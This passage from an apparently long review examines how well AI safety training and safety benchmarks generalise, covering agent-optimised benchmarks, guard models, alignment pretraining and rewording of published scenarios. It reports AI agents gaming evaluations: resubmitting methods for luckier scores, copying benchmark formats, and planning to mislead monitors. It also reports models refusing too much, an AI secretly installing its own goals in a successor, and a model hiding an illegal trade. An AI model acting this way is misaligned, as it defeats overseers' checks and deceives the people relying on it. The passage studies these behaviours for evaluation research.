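The single-benchmark searches also rewarded models for refusing too much. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. At least one rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum to pass was 58%.

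#### How the hidden benchmark became validation data

After each search, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method with the highest score on the hidden benchmark, which nobody had yet used to make a decision, for further testing. Luck usually accounts for some of the winner's lead in such a comparison, as with the best of the twenty training mixtures earlier, so the winner's score is too high on average.

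The hidden benchmark had therefore become validation data, and the researchers call it that. To avoid bias in their hidden-benchmark results, they reported the method that led on the optimised benchmarks, which they had chosen without using its hidden score. The method they chose with the hidden benchmark needed another test, so they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test while a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. They did not use Petri scores to choose any method in these experiments. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

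Chen and colleagues also used Petri to check how far the optimised scores could be trusted, auditing methods from the bottom, middle and top of the rankings for two failures. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method near the middle 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The mid-ranked methods had already achieved most of the improvement, and higher benchmark scores beyond that brought little or no further gain on Petri. Four methods for each of two failures aren't enough to establish the pattern, and the researchers offer other explanations, including that small models may already have been close to the safest behaviour they could reach.

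In other experiments, the agents optimised Petri scores directly. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best resulting model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Petri could no longer serve as a held-out test because the agent had optimised for it. When a team of agents did the same with an open model, GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring attempt got 48.0 but failed the check for excessive refusal. The best attempt that passed all the checks got 21.6.

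#### Cheating

Chen and colleagues had forbidden the agents to use benchmark data. One monitoring system checked the agents' code before training, and another reviewed the record of each run afterwards, including the agents' chains of thought. The researchers excluded 39 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating, some of them for more than one kind. In 26 runs, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format. One of these agents planned to describe its formatting exercises as generic so the monitor would not notice that they resembled IFEval. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the system that checked its proposal.

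The researchers didn't report a method from any of the 39. Only one reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky resubmission. The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Human researchers can do all of these things too, and they may not write down their reasons.

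### Withholding a whole category

A stricter way to test generalisation is to leave an entire kind of harm out of training. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to be helpful without any safety training. More than 90% of the resulting model's responses to harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples, which covered many kinds of harm for some copies and only harassment or only illegal activity for others.

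Requests often fit several categories, so the researchers removed harassment examples that also involved weapons, and examples of illegal activity that also involved misinformation. They could then test the models on categories missing from the fine-tuning data. The models trained on one category were less safe than those trained on many, but much safer than the original model, both on HarmBench as a whole and on the withheld categories. Even the least safe single-category model had a harmful response rate about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's.

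This is the clearest case of generalisation in these experiments, but it has limits. Requests for harassment and for help with a weapon are both direct requests for something harmful, and refusing is the right response to both. The original model was also so unsafe that learning to refuse more often was bound to help. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so it can't measure excessive refusal.

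Another part of the experiment suggests that the models learned more than refusal. The researchers prepared four versions of the safety examples. Three followed different schools of ethics: consequentialism, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) and virtue ethics. The fourth treated the AI as subordinate to humans. The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. The models trained on consequentialist responses to a single category agreed more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones, though neither the statements nor anything like them had appeared in the fine-tuning. The pattern was weaker for the models trained to be subordinate.

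The best ethical approach also depended on how far the test was from the training data. When the training covered many kinds of harm, the virtue-ethics model was the safest on HarmBench. When it covered only harassment, the consequentialist model was significantly safer than the rest. A developer who compared the approaches only on familiar kinds of harm would have picked virtue ethics without seeing that the ranking could change.

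### Guard models and unfamiliar failures

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, withheld whole kinds of failure from guard models, which read conversations and flag unsafe ones. Existing guard models have trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure they haven't seen, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. To check for leaks, they had a judge model look for each kind in a sample of the training data. It usually found matches in less than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

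They set each guard model's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data. The table gives the results for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Unsafe conversations | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| From the same source as the training data | 90.8% |
| Assistant tries to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% |
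| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% |
| False claims about missing or failed tools | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% |

The average for the seven unfamiliar failures is 31%, but the results vary too much for the average to be very informative. (The paper's own average of 39% includes the familiar conversations.) A developer with only the 90.8% figure could not have known that the guard model would catch most controlling answers and no insecure code. When Feng and colleagues combined the guard model with two detectors of unusual text, the average for the seven rose to 39%, but the combination still caught almost none of the tool deception or insecure code.

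To test whether broader training data would solve the problem, the researchers trained a guard model on the original data and six of the seven failures, then tested it on the seventh. They repeated this for each failure. Some of the improvement likely came from similarities between failures. For instance, training on one kind of deception about tools helped with the other.

To test whether diversity itself helped, Feng and colleagues compared each all-but-one model with six separate models, each trained on the original data plus one of the other failures. They counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. If the failures merely resembled each other, the six together should catch about as much as the all-but-one model. The all-but-one models did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but only about as well on most of the other failures. The researchers concluded that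 diversity helps with some failures but cannot be relied on.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the all-but-one model. Each of the six separate models could wrongly flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, and allowing more false flags also catches more unsafe conversations. Diversity may have helped more than the comparison suggests. The results also come from models that classify conversations, and an assistant that chooses its own actions may generalise differently.

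### Copies of a test in pretraining

In all these experiments, the researchers tried to keep the test items themselves out of training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, a study published by the research group EleutherAI, examines the effect of deliberately including them, though for mathematics rather than safety. The researchers pretrained models of various sizes on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems with written solutions. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size.

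The researchers used scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as it grows and trains on more data. These formulas include a floor, the lowest loss a model of any size could reach. Even one copy of the test in the training data brought models' loss below the floor for uncontaminated data.

Further pretraining on fresh text weakened the effect of the contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems could raise or lower the test score, depending on the amount of contamination. So if a developer compares scores before and after fine-tuning, the difference may depend partly on the model's pretraining data. Long solutions were exponentially harder to memorise than short ones, and making the models' word choice more random reduced the advantage from contamination.

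Some of this may apply to safety tests. A refusal can be a single sentence, so its length would do little to prevent memorisation. But refusals to different requests are often nearly identical, while each mathematics problem needs its own solution. A model can therefore refuse correctly without having memorised anything about the request, so the size of the effect in mathematics is a poor guide to its size in safety.

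### Why the results differ

The difference is partly due to how closely the new situation resembles the training. Del Pinal and colleagues' models went from refusing one kind of harmful request to refusing another. Feng and colleagues' guard models had learned from ordinary harmful-request prompts, and then had to detect an assistant lying about a failed tool during a task that involved no harmful request. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4's chat-based safety training gave it little guidance on how to act as an agent with access to a company's email.

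It also matters how many different behaviours would score well. A model optimised for one jailbreak benchmark can improve by reacting to that benchmark's style of attack or by refusing more of everything. Using three benchmarks with different attacks, plus a check on harmless requests, rules out many of these shortcuts. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour, which Kutasov and colleagues emphasise, may work similarly, since there are many reasons not to sabotage a rival and only some apply to blackmail. But honeypot training with ethical reasoning still failed to improve the audit results, so explanations weren't enough on their own.

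Developers could use these ideas to design better training data, but they can't yet use them to predict the result. Chen and colleagues found that generalisation depended on which benchmark the agents had optimised and was hard to predict before running the experiment. Scores on familiar tests didn't help predict it. The method that closed 70.9% of the gap on one prompt-injection benchmark did worse on the other two.

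## Prompts derived from a corpus and put to models pretrained without it

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to filling all four cells of the comparison described earlier. It trained language models from scratch, with and without a collection of documents about how AI systems behave. It then gave every model the same two sets of questions, one matched to the documents and one withheld.

They were testing an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is trained on a great deal of text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, so when a user tells it that it is an AI, it may predict that it will act the same way.

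### From safety writing to questions to documents

The researchers collected 135 blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts on AI safety, along with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development. They gave each text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for scenarios based on the risks discussed in it, which produced 2,671 "article" questions. Ten chapters of a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, produced another 1,503, for a total of 4,174.

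Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one passage of *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 has to work out how to make its successor loyal to it. Claude turned this into a question in which an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. Claude's instructions were to make the misaligned action tempting but clearly wrong to a careful reader.

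Other language models then wrote training documents based on the article questions. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts, film summaries and science fiction, and explained why the AI chose as it did. The full collection has nearly 15 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens. The models wrote no documents for the textbook questions.

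The article questions are tied to the corpus more closely than most corpus-derived prompts. A developer with an existing safety corpus would write questions from it, but these researchers wrote the questions first and generated the documents from them. Each question therefore has thousands of closely related documents in the corpus. The document writers were told not to repeat the answer options word for word, so a search for shared phrases could miss much of this overlap.

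### Four models and their scores

All four main models have 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the models had already been trained on the test's format.

The researchers trained the unfiltered model on ordinary web text, including text about AI. For the filtered model, they removed documents that mentioned AI companies, technical AI terms or fictional villains such as Skynet, as well as documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text. They trained the other two models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of each model's training data. One model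 got the alignment documents and the other the misalignment documents.

The researchers asked each model every question in eight ways, combining four prompt formats with both orders of the answers. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
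| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

### Working through the four cells

For the alignment documents, the exposed model is the one that read them and the unexposed model is the unfiltered one. Misaligned choices fell by 36 points on the article questions and 34 points on the textbook questions, so the part of the improvement tied to the corpus is

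(45 − 9) − (40 − 6) = 2 points

Taken at face value, nearly everything the model learned from the documents carried over to questions that had no documents of their own.

Misaligned choices fell by 80% on the article questions and 85% on the textbook questions, so in proportional terms the documents appear to have helped slightly more with the questions they didn't cover. Comparing odds also favours the textbook questions. The drop in percentage points was larger on the article questions, but the unfiltered model started with fewer misaligned choices on the textbook questions, so there was less room for improvement there. Because the direction of the difference depends on the scale, this comparison is best read as finding no clear difference between the two sets. The standard errors on the unfiltered model's scores are also about 2 points each, as large as the estimated difference in points.

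By contrast, the misalignment documents raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions and by roughly zero on the textbook questions, so almost the whole effect was limited to questions derived from the corpus. These results alone don't establish that good examples generalise and bad ones don't. The researchers also trained models on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. The next table shows the change from the unfiltered model, in percentage points.

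| Documents | When the model read them | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Throughout | −35.5 | −33.7 |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | −38.7 | −35.3 |
| Alignment | At the end | −43.8 | −39.0 |
| Misalignment | Throughout | +6.1 | +0.5 |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | +22.5 | +20.2 |
| Misalignment | At the end | +28.8 | +28.3 |

When misalignment documents were added only late in training, their effect generalised almost completely to the textbook questions, even though these models trained on about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model that had the documents throughout. That model's misalignment rate dropped early in midtraining, while it was still training on misalignment documents at the same rate. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

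The third row also shows how the choice of scale can mislead. The apparent effect of nearly 5 points tied to the corpus is almost entirely the difference between the unfiltered model's two starting scores, because the model in that row chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time on both sets.

#### Checking the estimate with the filtered model

The filtered model can be used to check the method. It read none of the synthetic documents, so it had no special preparation for the article questions and the formula should give about zero. Instead it gives

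(45 − 31) − (40 − 22) = −4 points

Results on the textbook questions seem to shift more in response to a general change in the training data. If they also shifted more in response to the alignment documents, the estimate of 2 points is too low.

There is another reason to doubt that estimate. The unfiltered model never saw the synthetic documents, but it had read ordinary discussion of AI, perhaps including some of the older essays behind the questions. The researchers also trained a filtered model with alignment documents added throughout, and it chose the misaligned action 4% of the time on both sets. Using the plain filtered model as the baseline gives

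(31 − 4) − (22 − 4) = 9 points

Here the proportional fall is also larger on the article questions, at 86% against 82%. The two scales disagree again for the filtered models that read the documents late, so the 9-point figure is also uncertain. The estimate of how much of the fall was tied to the corpus depends heavily on what the unexposed model had read, but the main result doesn't. In all six comparisons between a model with alignment documents and its baseline, misaligned choices on the textbook questions fell by more than 80%.

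Two other features of the study make differences of a few percentage points hard to interpret. The researchers trained each model only once, since a run takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, and their standard errors measure only the variation across the eight ways of asking. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer because of its position. Each question appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. Some of the unfiltered model's 45% may therefore come from position rather than a preference for misaligned actions.

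### How different the textbook questions were

The textbook questions serve as the independent prompts, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both these and the article questions in the same format, and the sources cover many of the same risks. In one published article question, an AI finds a security hole that would let it copy itself to an outside server. In a textbook question, an AI finds a way through several layers of safety measures. In both, the aligned answer is to report the problem and the misaligned answer is to exploit it.

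In many of the other published examples, the aligned AI likewise tells its overseers something or accepts a limit to its own disadvantage. A model could learn from the alignment documents that AIs report problems, which would raise its scores on both sets. The four-cell formula would subtract this gain, whether it came from a useful disposition or from a habit of choosing the option that mentions reporting. The formula can detect only what the model learned about the particular article scenarios. Opoku and Banahene's paraphrased arithmetic questions had the same problem, since much of the effect of leaked questions carried over to them.

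The researchers also tried two kinds of positive fiction during midtraining. One was out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other was 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified by a made-up token, and they tested that model by telling it that it was this being. Models trained on either kind did much worse on the article and textbook questions than models trained on the documents based on the article questions. The researchers acknowledge that those documents' similarity to the test "may be the primary driver" of the difference.

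They also suggest that models learn less per token from stories because much of the text is plot and scenery, and that a model this small may struggle to apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions. Testing these explanations would require stories based on the article questions, or plain factual documents about unrelated situations. Kutasov and colleagues succeeded with fictional stories, but they combined the stories with documents about Anthropic's constitution, so their result doesn't settle the matter.

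A personality questionnaire served as a test that resembled the alignment documents less. Before post-training, training on these documents lowered the models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but made little difference to the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the reduction.

### After post-training

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, which consisted of about 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO. The main text of *Alignment Pretraining* gives the results for the article questions, and its appendices add the textbook questions and three public models of similar size. The public models had not read the synthetic documents, so they form a small evaluation fleet alongside the researchers' own. These are the rates of misaligned choices without a system prompt:

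| Post-trained model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 27% | 19% |
| Alignment documents throughout | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 43% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 17% | 12% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 15% | 11% |

The alignment documents still made a large difference on the textbook questions, though the gap with the unfiltered model shrank from 34 points to 20, partly because the unfiltered model improved. The model with alignment documents also got slightly worse, rising from 6% to 10%. The researchers attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which were mostly about users seeking harmful help, while the questions are about AIs deceiving people and seeking power.

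The part tied to the corpus is again about 2 points. With three other system prompts, such as "You are an AI assistant", it ranges from −0.6 to 0. So the advantage that remained after post-training is about as large on the withheld questions as on the matched ones.

System prompts mattered more to the scores themselves. On the textbook questions, a system prompt telling the unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant raised its share of misaligned choices from 29% to 39%, almost back to the level before post-training. A developer who tested it only without a system prompt would have thought post-training had helped much more than it did in a more typical setting.

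The model trained on misalignment documents throughout ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one on both sets. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has been exposed to more of it early. But the models trained on those documents late remained worse than the unfiltered model, at 38% and 39% on the textbook questions.

The questions distinguish between ordinary small models. On the textbook questions, Llama 2 chose the misaligned action more than three times as often as either Olmo model. The public models' results also show that a model can score low without the alignment documents. When the system prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, Olmo 2 chose the misaligned action on 4% of textbook questions and the exposed model did so on 7%. Because the public models also had different pretraining and post-training, comparing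 them with the exposed model can't measure the effect of the documents. The unfiltered model is a much better baseline for that.

### From choosing an answer to taking an action

Choosing to report a security hole in a multiple-choice question is very different from reporting one during a real task. The researchers used multiple-choice questions because models of this size can't manage long tasks with tools. They describe their scores as measures of a model's tendencies, not of its ability to carry out a harmful plan.

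As a check on the questions, GPT-5.2 answered them under two different prompts. It chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This supports the labels on the answers, apart from a few debatable ones. For example, one question treats it as misaligned for an AI to keep its instructions secret when it has been told to. But the result also means that a capable model can easily tell which answer the testers want, so a good score from such a model is weak evidence of what it would do.

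Some evidence suggests that the questions detect real changes in behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, the models chose many more misaligned actions in the test and also gave extreme answers to unrelated open-ended questions. The alignment documents did not consistently protect against this. A model could start with a very low misalignment score on both question sets and still become broadly misaligned after a little harmful fine-tuning.

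OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether the effect extends to more realistic situations. The researchers started with a base model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 alignment documents from the original study, another on the same number of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training because it might have hidden the effect of the documents.

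On the article questions, the three versions ranked as expected, with the alignment version best and the misalignment version worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which OpenAI describes as only "slightly further from the training distribution".

The order did not hold on other tests. Across seven chat tests, the alignment and misalignment versions usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither kind of text. The alignment version did better on a blackmail scenario, but the misalignment version did better on a test of sustained concern for human well-being. On tests where the model acts as an agent, including impossible coding tasks that test whether it cheats, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

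The misalignment version's bad examples raised the score on the well-being test even more than the alignment version's good examples did, so something other than examples of good behaviour must have raised the scores. Without this control, the alignment version's higher score would have looked like evidence that good examples had taught good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made AI alignment more prominent to the model. They may also have made the model better at recognising tests, which the experiment didn't check.

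This is a reason to doubt that models that do well on the textbook questions will behave well in realistic tasks, but it doesn't directly test the original models. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion for the models trained on the documents throughout, and added it only after pretraining. Its model was also more capable and went through extensive reinforcement learning. The effect could have faded for any of these reasons, or because the tests were less similar to the documents.

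### Reusing the questions

The researchers released their questions, documents and models, which made the follow-up experiment possible. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the 4,174-question collection into an open-ended test, in which the model writes its own answer instead of choosing between two prepared options, though the scenarios are still the ones Claude wrote. The paper used it as one of six tests of whether bad behaviour learned from risky advice spreads to other situations.

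Publication also makes it harder to find unexposed models, because web text collected after the release may contain the questions with their correct answers, or some of the millions of documents written from them. The textbook questions are no longer safely held out either, because anyone can train on them or generate documents from them.

Prior exposure is less of a problem when researchers compare versions of the same base model, as O'Brien and colleagues do, because all the versions start with the same exposure. It could still make the differences between them smaller. It is more of a problem when comparing models from different developers, because one developer may have filtered out the released files while another trained on them.

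## Released models on published and newly written prompts

Outsiders can rarely experiment on a released model in this way, because they can't retrain it and usually can't see its training data. They can instead compare its results on published prompts, which may be in that data, with its results on unpublished prompts. This comparison still doesn't reveal what the training data contained. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that when a developer keeps a model's weights private, the truthful way to record contamination is often as "unknown".

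The gap between the two scores mixes several things together:

published score − new score = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty + chance

The subtraction gives only the combined effect of exposure and the difference in difficulty. To learn the effect of exposure alone, a researcher needs a separate estimate of how much harder the new prompts are.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

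In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and other organisations on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones that Young wrote. The public prompts came from published collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. Each model judged each prompt once. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. Young gives both figures for nine of the models, and all nine did worse on the new prompts. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

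Some of these drops have little to do with detecting harm. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard model that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it will score better on the public set even if it is equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both. Young's totals are enough to estimate what share of the harmful prompts each model caught:

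| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
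| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The estimates assume that each model recognised the ten new harmless prompts as often as it recognised harmless prompts in general. If it didn't, the last column could be off by up to about 7 points.

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy was 26 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, almost entirely because the two sets had different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. It caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about 30% of the harmful new ones, and the difference in mix explains almost none of its drop in accuracy.

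#### Novelty or difficulty

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on them. But the new prompts were also harder to classify. Young describes the JailbreakBench prompts as explicitly harmful and the new ones as resembling legitimate professional requests, so a guard model that had seen neither set would probably have done worse on the new one too.

The error rates within the public set show how much difficulty matters. Across all ten models, the error rate was between 9% and 28%, depending on the JailbreakBench category. On two public collections of jailbreaks, it was 55% and 57%, even though one of them dates from 2022–2023. Public prompts can therefore still be hard. The models may have trained more on JailbreakBench than on those collections, so exposure could explain part of the difference.

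Testing a guard model known not to have seen the public prompts would help separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty, because the model's drop in performance on the new prompts would estimate the difference in difficulty. Matching the two sets for difficulty in advance would also help. Without either control, Young's results are consistent with a large effect of exposure or with none, and Young acknowledges that they can't establish contamination.

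The small gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young describes as the best generaliser, is also weak evidence of generalisation because the model caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. It explicitly allowed 12.5% of them, which implies that more than a third of its responses to harmful prompts contained no clear verdict. In 11% of all cases, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

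Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B had the highest accuracy on the new prompts but were the worst at recognising harmless ones, with 66% and 64% correct. Their false alarms barely lowered their accuracy because 93% of the test prompts are harmful. Qwen3Guard's fall from first place to fifth is a good reason not to choose a guard model by its public score alone, but this test can't show which model would be the best replacement.

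The margin of error for accuracy on the new prompts is about 8 points either way, which is larger than Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's gap but far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's. This margin covers only the chance variation from sampling 145 prompts from a larger pool of similar prompts. It doesn't account for bias in how the prompts were written, and Young, who wrote them, warns that they may favour kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

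### A detector that scored zero

Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger drop. They tested protectai-v2, a small model that detects prompt injection, on 50 prompts that a language model had generated for them. It got a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on these, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which they describe as unseen. They call this evidence of memorisation.

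The two sets are an odd choice for showing that. The 50 prompts were synthetic and private, so protectai-v2 could not have trained on them, although Neves and colleagues note that the language model that generated them may have reproduced publicly known attacks. They treat JailbreakBench, the published benchmark, as unseen because it was released after the detector. If new prompts resemble old attacks, a detector could score highly on them either because it memorised those attacks or because it learned to recognise them.

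The sets also test different things. JailbreakBench contains plain harmful requests and harmless ones on similar topics, but no prompt injections, so a detector built to find injections could flag nothing in JailbreakBench and still be working as intended.

The zero itself depends on the detector's threshold, the score above which it flags a prompt. Neves and colleagues say they tried a range of thresholds and reported the best F1 score. But half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would catch all the harmful prompts and be right half the time:

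F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

No search over thresholds could therefore have ended at zero. The detector also ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 60% of the time, which is poor but better than chance. Most likely, nearly all its scores for these prompts fell below a fixed threshold.

Thresholds also had a large effect on the researchers' own detector, GuardNet. Raising the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 score on the 50 synthetic prompts from 0.77 to 0.92 without further training. On JailbreakBench, its best F1 score was 0.71, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. A researcher comparing a detector on two sets should fix the threshold beforehand and report a measure that doesn't depend on it.

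### Rewording a published scenario

Rewording a published prompt is one way to write new prompts that are more comparable with it. The Aithos Foundation, which studies the reliability of AI decisions, did this with a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues released in November 2023. In it, a language model trades shares for a company in financial trouble and receives a tip about an unannounced merger. Trading on the tip would be illegal, but in the original study GPT-4 often did so and then hid the reason from its manager.

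Aithos Foundation's *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* describes a first test with 36 versions of the scenario, run 300 times each on seven models. The GPT and Claude models never made the illegal trade. The other four did, at rates that depended heavily on details that should not matter. Llama 3.3 made the trade 43% of the time when its employer was called Meridian Partners and 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. A single reworded prompt is therefore a poor comparison for the original, because any difference could be due to an arbitrary choice of words.

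All four models made the illegal trade more often with the published wording than with the average reworded version. This surprised the researchers, who had expected safety training to make models behave better in a well-known scenario.

For a second test, in January 2026, they wrote 200 new versions. Fifty were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran every version 100 times on each of eight models and reported four patterns in Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*:

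- Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade.
- Llama 2 made it more often as the prompt got longer, and the published wording did not stand out from others of similar length.
- Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3 and Qwen 2 did worst with the published wording and versions of similar length.
- Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 almost never made the trade in much shorter versions, but did so about 31% and over 85% of the time with the published wording.

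Qwen 3 also did well with much longer versions, but Llama 3.3 did not. Llama's results were lower on average than with the published wording, though they were still high and varied widely.

#### What could make the published wording worse

Many of the models did worst with the published wording, which should have been the safest if they had memorised refusals to this scenario. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, propose that a safety prompt that enters training data can create a blind spot around itself. A model that trained on the original study might have learned to make the trade from its account of an AI doing so. This is plausible because *Alignment Pretraining* found that documents about misbehaving AIs could make small models choose more misaligned actions. Scheurer and colleagues had included a canary string, a distinctive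 piece of text that lets developers find and exclude a document, but it works only if they search for it.

However, models that should not have seen the scenario showed the same pattern. Claude Haiku 3, for example, also did worst near the published wording, although its training data should predate publication. The Aithos Foundation suggests that the published wording may be unusually good at provoking the illegal trade. That would not be surprising, since a scenario is more likely to become well known if models misbehave in it. If so, rewording the scenario would usually make it less effective, even for a model that had never seen it.

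The results for Qwen 3 don't suggest that it memorised the exact text, because versions of similar length produced similar rates. Much shorter or longer versions may change the pressure on the model or the prominence of the tip, even if they describe the same illegal act, so the test can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of length and emphasis. Some training cutoff dates are only community estimates, so it is not always clear which models could have seen the scenario.

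Exposure could still bias a safety score in either direction. Training on refusals could make a model look safer on a published prompt than it is elsewhere, while training on an account of misbehaviour could make it look less safe. The Aithos results are consistent with the second effect but don't establish it. Because all 200 versions describe one scenario, even a perfect result is only narrow evidence of safety. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade, but it misbehaved 22% of the time in Anthropic's honeypots.

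### Duplicates inside the benchmarks

Comparisons between published and new prompts also depend on how many different things the published prompts test. A benchmark of 500 requests for the same few things provides much less information than its size suggests.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity of every pair of prompts in each of two popular safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. Because no threshold is standard, they compared each benchmark with a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, at 16% compared with 3.5% for its mathematics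 sample.

A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also complained that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially.

Statisticians have a standard formula for the effective number of tests when items come in groups:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

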